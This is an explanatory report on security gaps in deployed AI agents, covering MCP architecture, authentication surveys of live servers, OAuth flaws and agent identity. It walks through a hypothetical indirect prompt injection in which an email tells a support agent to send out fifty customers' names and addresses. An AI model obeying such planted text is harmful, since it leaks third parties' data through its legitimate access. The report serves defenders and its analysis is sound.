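# Security gaps in deployed AI agents: authentication, guardrails and missing standards

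## What a deployed agent is and what securing it means

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human involvement. A tool is a function the model can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort mail and keep business records up to date. An agent needs credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) for the systems it works on. Securing an agent means controlling who can make it act, with what authority and within what limits. Engineers have long secured ordinary software with logins, access rights and logs. All three are less reliable for agents, because an agent's next action depends on text it has just read, which a stranger may have written.

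### How an agent works

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, define an agent as a hybrid of conventional software and AI models. It typically has one or more language models, a memory that holds knowledge and earlier steps, a set of tools, and an outside environment that the tools access. Some tools only retrieve information, while others take actions such as writing a file, sending an email or running a command.

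Suppose a mail-order company runs a support agent that reads customer email and updates the customer database. The agent starts when a customer emails to say she has moved and gives her new address. The program around the model combines the company's standing instructions, the email and descriptions of the available tools into one text. The model processes this text and writes a request to call a tool, say `find_customer`, with the customer's email address as the input. The program makes the call and adds the returned record to the text. The model processes the longer text and writes a request to call `update_customer` with the new address. The program makes that call too and adds the confirmation, and the model writes a reply to the customer. The agent repeats this loop of reading, choosing a tool and acting until the model writes no more tool requests.

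Such agents are ordinary commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 business platforms. Eight build agents that act through connectors to customer-record systems, and agents on several of the 13 start on an event such as a new email and run without human involvement.

Kim and colleagues point out that developers of traditional software largely fix the workflow in advance, whereas an agent's workflow can depend on the task and on whatever text comes in. No programmer wrote down the support agent's sequence of finding the customer and then updating the address. Reading the agent's code therefore gives an engineer only limited help in working out what it might do. Its list of tools and credentials is a better guide, because they limit what any sequence of steps could achieve.

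Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions, each running from least to most flexible: trust in inputs, sensitivity of the data the agent can reach, workflow, actions, memory, tools and user interface. They argue that more flexibility generally gives attackers more opportunities. The support agent does badly on three dimensions because anyone can send it text, the model decides the order of steps, and some of its tools change records. It does better on others because its tools form a short, known list and the sensitive data it can reach is in one database.

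### Prompt injection

Suppose a different email contains a complaint about a late parcel, followed by an instruction, worded like a system notice, to look up the fifty most recent customers and include their names and addresses in the reply. If the model complies, the company has suffered a prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions in text it should have treated as data.

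Kim and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker controls part of the user's input, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent later retrieves, such as a web page or a document. The email is an indirect injection because the company is the agent's user and the attacker only supplies material for the agent to pick up. The attack takes little effort because the attacker needs only the address of the support inbox, not an account or access to the company's network.

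The weakness arises because the loop gives the model its instructions and the email as parts of the same text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to respect the marks, but a trained model only tends to respect them, and an attacker can keep trying until an attempt gets through. A support agent is more exposed than most because its job is to do what emails ask. A filter that discarded every request found in an email would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the customer who moved house from updating her address. Her request differs from the attacker's because she is entitled to what she asks for, which the model can't establish from the wording of her email.

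### Hosts, clients and servers

In the example, the agent reaches the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the MCP development kits a month. This is the company's own figure, and downloads are a poor guide to how many agents are running.

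The Model Context Protocol documentation defines three roles: host, server and client. The host is the AI application. For an individual, this might be Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code; for the mail-order company, it is the program that runs the support agent. The server is the program that offers tools. The client is a component that connects the host to a server, and the host creates a separate client for each server.

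A client first requests a list of tools from its server. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and the host merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry for the model. When the model calls a tool such as `update_customer`, the host intercepts the request, routes it to the right server and adds the result to the conversation.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent. Servers get only the context they need, and the full conversation stays with the host. This protects privacy, but it also splits up the information useful for a security check. Suppose a database server receives an `update_customer` call with a record number and a new address. From that message alone, the server's operator cannot tell whether an honest request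 or a planted instruction led the model to make the call. The host's operator has the conversation but cannot see the other programs that may be calling the same server.

### Local and remote servers

How much checking a server needs depends largely on where it runs. A local server runs on the user's own machine. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the standard input and output streams that the operating system gives every program. No network is involved. The server gets any credentials it needs from its environment, such as settings stored on the machine. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, place such a server within the same trust boundary as the host, because whoever can start it has already logged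 in to the computer.

A local server can still do serious damage if an injected instruction reaches it. Some developers also run local servers over web connections instead of the standard streams, which may allow a malicious web page to reach the server through the user's browser by DNS rebinding. The specification therefore requires servers that use web connections to check where each request comes from, and recommends that local ones accept connections only from the same machine.

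A remote server is a network service that runs on its provider's infrastructure, as Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* describes, and has a web address to which clients send requests. It typically serves many clients. The mail-order company's database server is remote. The supplier of the customer-record software runs it, and the support agent connects to it over the internet. A web address does not restrict who can send requests to it, so the server must restrict access itself, as the login screen did for the local server.

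The MCP specification leaves much of this to the builder. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), remote servers "should" implement proper authentication for all connections. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside with good reason, while "must" marks a requirement. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, in the same wording as the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification. A separate, non-binding Model Context Protocol tutorial strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle emails, documents or databases, which covers the support agent.

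### Five questions about one agent

Asking whether the support agent is "secure" runs together several things that different people control and that fail in different ways.

1. Who may call the tools? Someone has to check who or what is making a request to the database server (authentication) and decide what that party may then do (authorization).
2. Whose rights does the agent use? It could act with the rights of the customer who wrote, of the employee in charge of the inbox, or of a service account that can change every record. Delegation means giving the agent limited authority to act for a person or system, with both parties on record.
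3. What stops a harmful action? A guardrail is a check that blocks, filters or limits an agent's inputs, outputs or actions. Containment limits what the agent can reach, and its surroundings enforce the limit (a sandbox, a network rule) whatever the model asks for.
4. How do outsiders recognise the agent? The customer may want to know that no person wrote the reply. So may the courier whose website the agent visits to trace a parcel.
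5. Which shared rules govern all this? One firm trained the model, another built the host and a third runs the MCP server. Without common standards, each pair of them has to settle the other four points afresh.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unresolved. Suppose the database server requires an access token, a credential sent with each request, and the support agent has a valid token for that server. When the email about the late parcel arrives, the model generates a request for fifty customer records, the client attaches the token, and the server validates it and returns the records. The customers' addresses are now on their way to a stranger, even though every access check worked. Security engineers call the agent a confused deputy, a program with legitimate rights that someone without those rights has tricked into using them.

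The reverse failure takes no cleverness to exploit. If the company installs an excellent filter for malicious emails but the database server accepts requests from anyone, an attacker can bypass the agent and its filter by calling the server directly. Zhou and colleagues found a very similar case in an MCP server for customer records. The server was intended for internal use, and its operators had mistakenly left out authentication. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

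Limiting an agent's rights also limits the harm when its guardrails fail. If the agent could access only the record of the customer who sent each email, the injected request for fifty records would yield one. The model would still have followed the attacker's instruction, but the attacker would have gained little. This restriction follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a party only the access its current task needs. But anyone can forge the sender line of an email, so the company would have to verify the sender before limiting the agent to that customer's record. Some support work, such as merging duplicate accounts, also needs access to several records at once.

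Identifying an agent to outsiders provides limited protection. If the agent signs its requests to the courier's website, the courier can verify which company's agent is calling, but the signature is just as valid when an injected email has sent the agent there. Following the shared rules doesn't guarantee protection either, at least under the present MCP specification. Authentication is recommended and authorization is optional, so a builder can leave a server open to the whole internet without breaking a mandatory requirement on either.

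### How researchers find out what deployed agents do

Researchers have three ways of learning how companies handle these matters in practice, and each has large blind spots.

One way to assess the security of deployed agents is to review what developers publish about them. Staufer and colleagues did this using documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, without experimental testing. They recorded "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. The distinction matters for security because a developer may have a protection and not disclose it. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but developers of only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments, so many of the gaps remained. A reviewer can also overestimate an agent's security, because a manual may describe a protection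 that does not work or that the customer has switched off.

Scanning live systems avoids that problem, because the researcher observes what a server does. Zhou and colleagues took 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines reachable over the internet. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server would. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server. The method identifies servers accurately, but its sample is skewed because it can miss servers behind firewalls, on private networks or behind the delivery networks that large websites use, and these may well be better maintained. A count of servers also gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a busy commercial service. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues randomly selected for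 closer inspection were test or demonstration deployments with no apparent sensitive data. This kind of scan also tests only access to the server, so it cannot show whether the agents that use the server have guardrails.

Questionnaires can cover agents on private networks, which scanners cannot reach. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, a figure that Staufer and colleagues cite. "At least experimenting" could mean anything from one employee's trial to a system that handles every customer email, and respondents decide for themselves what counts as an agent. Surveys are less reliable still on security, because respondents may not know that a colleague has connected an agent to the customer database, or may prefer not to report it. The firms that run surveys often sell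 advice or products in the same field, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

The resulting percentages also count different things: products in a documentation review, servers in a scan, and respondents in a questionnaire. Three figures for "agents without authentication" could therefore differ widely and all be correct. In the case of the mail-order company, a reviewer would read the manual of the platform it uses and might find authentication described there. A scanner would find the database server only if a search engine had indexed its address. The questionnaire would go to a manager, who may never have asked the software supplier whether the server checks tokens.

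## Authentication: who can call an agent's tools

The supplier that runs the mail-order company's database server must decide how to handle requests from the internet. It can answer everyone, require a fixed key or token it issued earlier, or use OAuth. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to their account with another service without giving that program the password.

In a Fudan-led study from May 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that of 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

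A server that returns weather forecasts can reasonably be left open, because it has no private data to protect and a login would only get in the way. Open servers are a problem when they expose private data, but the 40.55% counts both kinds. A closer inspection found mostly test servers and one exposed customer database, but Zhou and colleagues don't say how many servers they inspected, so the rate of such leaks can't be calculated.

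Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that the company, which scans the internet, had found 12,520 services by 28 April 2026 that listed their capabilities to any caller. Judging by tool names, 1,056 of them advertised direct database queries, 145 handled email and similar messages, and 43 managed customer contacts and sales. Censys called none of the tools and warns that many may not work. One server that seemed to publish a company's production settings and keys was most likely a decoy.

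### Static keys and tokens

A static key is a long secret string that the caller sends with each request and the server compares with its own copy. A match proves that the caller has the string but not who the caller is, so the server cannot tell apart five programs that share one key. This may be good enough for a single user with a single server, and Zhou and colleagues note that operators often use keys in such cases.

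The weak point is storage. An agent's host needs the key every time it connects, so the key has to be stored where the host can read it, often in a configuration file that programmers share along with their code. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports on a study by the company Hush Security of about 82,000 such files on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 12% of the places where a credential belongs, the file contained the credential itself rather than a reference to a safer store. Of the credentials whose expiry policy Hush could establish, 80% did not expire by default. Of those whose scope it could establish, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database.

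Deleting the key from the file doesn't end the exposure, because GitHub keeps earlier versions. Hush checked the history of 7,681 files with credentials and found 243 from which someone had removed a secret that was still visible in an older version. The company did not test the credentials, so some may no longer have worked. A scan of live servers misses this problem because it counts a server that requires a key as authenticated, even if the key is on a public web page.

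### How an OAuth login works, and where checks were missing

OAuth replaces the shared string with a token issued for one program after a user has approved it. Suppose an employee of the mail-order company connects the support agent to the supplier's database server. The login involves her browser, the agent's client, the MCP server and an authorization server, which logs people in and issues tokens. Zhou and colleagues followed this process on 119 live servers, using the code editor VS Code as the client and a program that recorded and altered the traffic. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

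A client must first find the authorization server and register with it. The client sends a request without a token, and the MCP server refuses it and points to the authorization server. The pointer sits at a standard path, so the login company Okta can fill in the details automatically, according to Okta's *List all authorization servers for an MCP server*. The authorization server then needs to know which program is asking. On the ordinary web, a developer registers each program once by hand. That is hard with MCP because many different desktop applications, code editors and command-line tools may connect to any server. With dynamic client registration, the client automatically submits its details and a redirect address for the login result, and gets an identifier back at once. The authorization rules in the MCP specification have changed several times, and dynamic registration is now a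 fallback to another, preferred method.

Whoever controls the redirect address receives the result of the login, so a server should check that address before issuing an identifier. Almost all the tested servers instead accepted any address from an anonymous applicant, so a stranger could get a genuine identifier for a program and tie it to their own address. A few servers didn't check that they had issued the identifier a program presented, so a program could use the name of a familiar application.

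Next, the employee has to consent to the connection. The client opens her browser at the authorization server and sends its identifier, its redirect address and a random value called the state. The response should include the same state, which ties it to the client's request. The employee logs in and sees a page that asks her to approve the connection. The server should compare the redirect address with the registered one and show it to her, but many consent pages left it out. Desktop clients commonly receive the result at an address on the employee's own computer, where another program may be listening, and the address on the page is one of the few clues she has about where the result will go.

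Once the user approves, her browser carries a short-lived authorization code to the redirect address, and the client exchanges the code for an access token. A website can prove its identity in this exchange with a secret stored on its own machines. A program on a user's laptop can't keep such a secret, because anyone with a copy of the program can extract it. All 119 servers dealt with clients like this.

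Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) protects the authorization code with a new secret for every login. Before opening the browser, the client generates a random string *v*, the verifier, and computes its hash, *c* = SHA-256(*v*), which is practically impossible to reverse. The client sends only *c* with the login request. It later sends *v* along with the authorization code. The server issues a token only if the hash of *v* equals the *c* it received earlier, so someone who intercepts the code cannot use it without *v*.

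That protection is lost if the server accepts logins without any *c*, or with the "plain" variant, in which *c* is the same as *v*. Most of the tested servers allowed one or the other. The server should also cancel each code after its first use, and a few did not.

PKCE protects an authorization code on its way to an honest client. It doesn't help if the stranger's own program started the login, because that program generated *v*. The loose registration in the first step is therefore the more basic weakness, because strict PKCE later doesn't fix it.

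Of the tested servers, 68% also acted as OAuth clients of another service. For example, the supplier's server might look up orders in the company's web shop, which another firm hosts. The server checks the agent's tokens, but it must obtain its own token for the shop through a second OAuth login. Some servers required PKCE for the first login and omitted it from the second. The server must also keep track of where to send the employee after she logs in to the shop. Forty servers wrote this return address into the state value, which passes through her browser, where someone could alter it. Seven servers accepted an altered address. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the address on the server and sending only a meaningless reference through the browser.

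Even after a flawless login, the server still has to check who is making each later call. Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that servers commonly reuse a stored authorization regardless of who is calling.

### What the tests of 119 servers found

Zhou and colleagues group the missing checks into nine flaws in four categories.

| Category (servers affected) | Flaw | What the server did | Servers |
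|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration (115) | Malicious registration binding | Accepted any redirect address from an anonymous applicant | 114 |
| | Blind client trust | Accepted identifiers it had never issued | 12 |
| Open client environment (102) | PKCE downgrade | Allowed logins without PKCE or with the plain variant | 81 |
| | Consent page bypass | Did not show the redirect address to the user | 72 |
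| Delegated authorization (18) | Layer inconsistency | Used PKCE on the first hop but not the second | 12 |
| | Nested context pollution | Accepted an altered return address | 7 |
| Common OAuth mistakes (34) | Open redirect | Accepted a redirect address other than the registered one | 28 |
| | Code replay | Accepted a code a second time | 6 |
| | Weak state | Used a missing or predictable state value | 3 |

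All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more categories. The detection program raised 379 alerts, and the researchers rejected 54 after checking by hand, which leaves the paper's total of 325 flaws. The paper's counts for the nine types of flaw add up to 335, and it doesn't explain the difference. The researchers reported the serious cases to the operators and obtained nine CVE identifiers, which are reference numbers in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Seven of the nine concern the redirect address at registration.

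The finding that "every server is flawed" depends heavily on this one flaw, since 96.6% of the servers failed on registration. Dynamic registration exists to admit programs that nobody has vetted, so a server that offers it will accept unfamiliar addresses unless someone maintains a list of permitted ones. One could fairly object that the 96.6% mostly reflects a design chosen for convenience, with the user's consent as the safeguard. That objection is weaker for the 72 of 119 servers that did not show the user the redirect address. Since 114 servers failed on registration, at least 67 had both problems. On more than half of the tested servers, then, strangers could register an address of their own and the user could not see it on the consent page.

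These flaws are still harder to exploit than an open server, because the attacker has to lure a real user into approving a login. Some combinations of flaws make the rest of the attack much easier. One server that could create, read, change and delete documents in a workspace accepted a foreign redirect address and did not require PKCE, so a stolen code was enough to take over the account.

Ordinary web logins have security gaps too. Zhou and colleagues cite *OAuch*, in which Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen (2022) tested 100 OAuth providers and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE downgrade worked against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE and against 68.1% of the MCP servers. Some flaw is therefore close to normal for OAuth, but the MCP servers' enforcement of PKCE looks weaker than usual. Weak enforcement also matters more for MCP because the clients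 have no stored secret to fall back on.

These percentages do not extend far beyond the 119 servers tested. Zhou and colleagues started with the 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that required no authentication, 573 they could not test and 7 that behaved oddly during login. The remaining 119 were about one in twenty of the OAuth servers.

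The selection probably makes security look worse than it is. All 119 servers had to support dynamic registration, the feature with the most common flaw, but 54% of the OAuth servers did not advertise it. Of the 573 servers that could not be tested, 316 had strict company access controls, which suggests that somebody was looking after them. The paper's discussion cites the fact that all 1,118 servers advertise dynamic registration as a sign that developers default to it, but the researchers had picked those servers because they advertised it. A better measure is the share of OAuth servers that advertised it, which was 46%.

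The 32 servers without authentication advertised an OAuth login but answered callers who had not gone through it. The 30.45% in the first count therefore includes some servers that offered OAuth without enforcing it.

### The audit of July 2026

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested how servers respond once a caller has access. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including certificate logs, code repositories, MCP directories and internet scanners, and ran the search four times between 15 and 24 July 2026. The searches confirmed 640 different servers. A test program then sent 414 of them a range of requests, some deliberately malformed or hostile, and compared the responses with normal behaviour.

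OAuth was missing from 380 of the 414 (91.8%). Padilla also confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand and filed them as security advisories, of which 19 were public when the paper appeared. One server let callers search a collection of documents and passed the search text unchecked into a database query, so a caller could make the query return more than it should. The maintainer has since released a fix. Such bugs have long been familiar in web software, and requiring a login would have limited who could reach them without removing them.

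Padilla reports that 687 tools on the confirmed servers could run operating-system commands without a credential, which would give any caller control of the machine. This figure needs caution because Padilla identified the tools by their names, descriptions and declared inputs, and sent only harmless test commands. It also exactly matches the number of "system control" services in Censys's April scan, and Padilla cites Censys data elsewhere in the paper. The match could be chance, but that would be surprising because Censys counted services among 12,520, while Padilla counted individual tools on 640 servers. A smaller Censys count is easier to interpret. Roughly 90 open servers advertised a tool called `run_command`, `shell_exec` or something similar.

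Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers three days later. That count would include switched-off test systems and closed laptops, so it doesn't mean that anyone fixed a security problem.

Padilla's paper is a preprint by one person, who also did all the manual checking. It gives no measured error rates for the automated tests, which matters because automated verdicts on MCP servers have a poor record. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, quotes a July 2026 study, *Rethinking MCP Security*, in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky and the researchers judged the signals unreliable. Padilla's 68 hand-checked vulnerabilities are therefore better supported than the much larger automated counts. The paper also wrongly says that Zhou and colleagues disclosed nothing to the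 affected companies. They did, and they have nine CVE identifiers from those disclosures.

### Why one study finds 40% and the other 92%

The two headline figures don't show that authentication got far worse between May and July, because they measure different things. The 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues is the share of servers with no authentication. Padilla's 91.8% is the share without OAuth, which includes servers that require a static key, though Padilla's discussion calls them all "unauthenticated". Adding the 2,312 servers with static keys or tokens to the 3,233 open ones brings the figure from Zhou and colleagues to 69.55% of 7,973 servers, which removes more than half of the gap.

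In Padilla's third run, anyone could call a tool without a credential on 106 of 464 servers (22.8%). By that measure, the July servers look better protected than those of Zhou and colleagues, so the choice of definition determines both the size and the direction of the difference. The lack of OAuth still matters, because static tokens were frequently predictable or empty in the cases that Padilla wrote up as advisories.

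The way each study admitted servers can explain the remaining difference between 69.55% and 91.8%. Zhou and colleagues kept any address that gave a valid MCP reply, and 59.45% of the servers they kept had some form of authentication. Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed the opening handshake for a caller without credentials. A server that responded by demanding a login stayed on the list of candidates and was never tested, so the count excluded well-configured OAuth servers. The 34 servers with OAuth among the 414 must have completed the handshake without credentials and asked for a login later.

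As a rough calculation, if four in five of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the first study had dropped out at the handshake and all the others had stayed, the share without OAuth would have risen from 69.55% to about 92%. Nobody has measured how many would drop out, and some servers with static keys would drop out too. But the rule could easily produce the gap without any change in how people run their servers.

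### Other scans, and whether anything is improving

Earlier scans had the same limitation to a greater degree. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes how the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers and checked 119 by hand (a different 119 from those in the Fudan-led study). All 119 listed their tools to anyone, as expected, because the company had searched for servers that respond to unauthenticated handshakes. The scan had taken place by 31 August 2025, when Anvilogic's *No Auth, No Control* (2025) summarised it. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a scan by the security-ratings firm Bitsight that also looked for servers accepting connections without authentication. Censys says that servers with a proper OAuth login would not have appeared in its data.

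The latest count is in Aleinikov (2026), *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, a personal engineering blog post that uses data from the server directory AllMCPs. On 30 November 2026 the directory tracked 8,774 hosted servers. It requested each server's list of tools without credentials, and 4,664 (53%) returned it. Another 34% enforced OAuth and 6% used keys. Among listings with an official or owner-verified badge, 44% enforced OAuth.

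| Scan | Which servers could enter the count | Servers | Open without credentials | Without OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, by August 2025 | Those answering an unauthenticated handshake | 119 checked | 100% | not reported |
| Censys, April 2026 | Those open to listing | 12,520 | all, by method | not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | Any with a valid MCP reply | 7,973 | 40.55% | 69.55% |
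| Padilla, July 2026 | Those completing an unauthenticated handshake | 414 (464 for the open share) | 22.8% | 91.8% |
| Aleinikov, November 2026 | Hosted servers in one directory | 8,774 | 53% | about 66% |

The table doesn't support a trend over time. Only the scans by Zhou and colleagues and by AllMCPs gave protected servers a fair chance of being counted. Between these two scans, the share of servers with OAuth rises from 30% to 34% and the open share from 41% to 53%, while the share using keys falls from 29% to 6%. Key use is unlikely to have fallen that far in about half a year. The two scans more likely covered different populations, because a company that hands out keys privately has little reason to advertise its server in a public directory. The tests also differ, which matters because a server that lists its tools openly may still require a key to run them.

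The same caution applies to growth and turnover. Censys's dataset grew from 12,520 services on 28 April to more than 21,000 on 6 May, but the company had only begun collecting this data on 24 April and was still finding servers that already existed. Padilla lost 41.6% of servers in three days, while Aleinikov reports that only 6% of the hosted servers added to the directory in September were offline by the end of November, presumably because people who register a server in a directory mean to keep it running. Establishing a real trend would require repeating one scan with the same sources and the same test, and none of these studies has done that over more than a few days.

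The counts also don't show how many people depend on each server. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) analysed the published code of 14,353 servers from an MCP registry and found that 7,156 had no stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. About half of these servers may therefore have almost no users. The study didn't contact live servers, so it doesn't show whether the servers with stars are better protected.

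An open server has not necessarily been attacked. *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) describes decoy MCP servers set up by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. One was open, one required a key, and one was made to look like a developer's machine with its key left in view. As of November 2025, GreyNoise had recorded no attacks aimed specifically at MCP. That is mildly reassuring about 2025 but weak evidence about late 2026, now that public search engines index thousands of open servers. Operators of open servers also have trouble noticing misuse, because without a login their records can show the network address a request came from but not which person or program sent it.

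## Agent identity and delegated authority: whose rights an agent uses

When the supplier's database server accepts a token from the support agent, it looks up the account behind the token and applies that account's rights. The mail-order company chose this account when it set the agent up. The account determines how many records the agent can reach, whose name appears in the log beside each change, and what the company can switch off if something goes wrong.

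### Four ways to give an agent an identity

The quickest way to get an agent running is to reuse an account that already works. Suppose a company has a service account (an account for programs, not people) called `crm-service`, used by a nightly import and a label-printing program, and gives the agent the same password. When the agent changes a customer's address, the log records that `crm-service` made the change. If wrong addresses appear, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent or the import is responsible, and disabling the account stops the import and the label printing along with the agent.

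The agent could instead use the identity of Dana, the employee in charge of the support inbox. Security engineers call this impersonation, though the term doesn't imply fraud. The database server cannot distinguish the agent from Dana, so the agent can do whatever she can, including things she would never ask of it, such as issuing refunds. If the agent has Dana's password, the company can revoke its access by changing the password, but this also locks Dana out until she gets the new one. If she connected the agent through an OAuth login, the authorization server can cancel the agent's token without affecting her account, although the database log may still show only her name.

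A dedicated identity, say `support-agent`, belongs only to this agent. The company can restrict it to reading contact details and changing addresses, and can disable it without affecting anyone. But if five employees direct the agent, the log doesn't record which of them it was working for.

Delegation lets an agent keep its own identity while its credential also names the person it acts for. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force published an extension to OAuth that lets a token name both a subject (the user, Dana) and an actor (the agent). The server can then allow a request only if Dana and the agent both have the right to make it. If Dana may issue refunds but the agent may not, the agent can't issue one on her behalf. Someone still has to program that rule into the server, because the token doesn't enforce it.

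| Arrangement | Who the log shows | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | `crm-service` | The account, which stops every program that uses it |
| User's own identity | Dana | Dana's password or session, or only the agent's token if it came from an OAuth login |
| Dedicated agent identity | `support-agent` | The agent, whoever it is working for |
| Delegation | `support-agent`, for Dana | The agent's authority to act for Dana, or the agent altogether |

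None of these log entries includes the email that led to the change, so the company still has to match the database log to the host's record of the conversation to find out why an address changed. The customer is missing from the log too, because she has no account on the database server.

### What organisations say they use

Figures on how common these arrangements are come from questionnaires. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, asked 228 IT and security professionals in an online survey how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports that 52% named an application or workload identity, 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity, while 12% were unsure.

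These answers add up to 174% because many organisations use more than one arrangement. The survey counted organisations, not agents, so a company with forty agents on a shared account and one agent with its own identity would count once under each heading. Baron's claim that most agents "borrow" an identity therefore goes beyond the data.

The most common answer, a workload identity, is also the hardest to classify. It belongs to a program, not a person. It is effectively a dedicated identity if only the agent runs under it, but close to a shared account if the agent is part of a larger application. None of the reported answers covers delegation with both parties named, so the survey doesn't show how common that is.

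An agent can have its own identity without having its own permissions. Only 18% of respondents said they typically determine an agent's access by the agent's own permissions. Another 25% used predefined rules or automation logic, 23% used the permissions of the human making the request, 11% relied on a shared account, 4% had no explicit limits and 16% were unsure. Just over half said agents sometimes (33%) or often (19%) inherit access originally meant for a human or another system.

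A much larger share, 74%, agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The question about inherited access deserves more weight, because respondents had to say how often that happens. The 74% only agreed with a general statement supplied by the survey, and most of them (53% of all respondents) agreed only "somewhat".

Baron also asked how often organisations rotate agents' credentials, which means replacing them so that stolen copies stop working. Of the respondents, 20% said their organisations did so continuously or at each use, 17% daily or weekly, 21% monthly or less often, and 9% rarely or never. The remaining 33% did not know, even though the respondents were IT and security professionals. However, 18% of respondents had said that their organisation used no agents. If they also answered this question, they could account for more than half of the "unsure" replies.

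Of the respondents, 28% said the security department is mainly responsible for how agents log in and what they can access, while 21% named development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% a specialist identity team. These figures mostly show that different companies give the job to different departments. Baron concludes that no single team owns the matter, but a company whose IT department is firmly in charge does have an owner. The 9% who reported no clear owner are better evidence of a problem.

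If an agent misbehaves, 49% of organisations can disable its identity, 49% can revoke its session tokens and 42% can shut down the computing environment it runs in. Baron treats the shutdown as the blunt option, but disabling an identity is just as blunt when other programs share it, because they are affected too. The 49% figure for disabling identities therefore doesn't show how many organisations could stop one agent alone.

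### The February report and the limits of both surveys

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), released in February, is based on a separate survey that received 285 responses in September and October 2025. According to the press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), 44% of organisations used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Only 21% kept a real-time register of their agents, and 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all environments.

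The last figure seems to clash with the January survey, in which 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that started them. The difference in wording can explain much of the gap. An organisation that can usually trace its agents in one system might agree with the January statement but still be unable to trace them "reliably" in "all environments".

The two surveys also differ on how many organisations have agents in production. The share was 40% in autumn 2025 but could be as high as 85% in January, when only 15% said that agents were not used in production. Use is unlikely to have doubled in about three months. The surveys probably reached different kinds of organisation, or respondents had different systems in mind when they read "agent". The January figures are also inconsistent with each other, since 18% had no agents at all, and at least that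 many should therefore have said that they had none in production.

Identity companies paid for both studies. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, commissioned and financed the January survey and helped write the questions. Strata Identity did the same for the earlier one. Two more identity companies have commissioned Alliance surveys on related subjects: Token Security, for one with 418 responses, and Oasis Security, for the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026). All four companies benefit if readers conclude that agents need new identity products.

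The funding probably affected the choice of questions and headlines more than the answers. In January, 32% of respondents said they could distinguish agents' actions from humans' "very clearly". Baron's summary describes the other 68% as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" the two, including those that chose a milder answer. The Cloud Security Alliance then used this stronger claim in its press release headline. Strata Identity's summary of the February report similarly describes organisations that "use or plan to use" static keys as already using them.

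Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, and an online survey of professionals is not a random sample. The difference between the 36% with dedicated identities and the 31% with human ones therefore means very little. It is safer to conclude that shared accounts are common, because that would be true even if the actual figure were well below 43%.

Security professionals haven't settled what an agent's identity should be. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* describes an Omdia survey of 400 security leaders in which only a slight majority of identity leaders regarded agents as a distinct category rather than another machine account. Omdia is a research firm whose analysts have business relationships with technology vendors.

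### The confused deputy

A dedicated identity doesn't stop an outsider from exploiting the agent's rights. Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could choose where it saved their output, and when one of them named the billing file in that directory, the compiler overwrote it. The user wasn't allowed to write to the file, but the compiler was, and it had no way to limit that permission to its own bookkeeping when it carried out users' requests.

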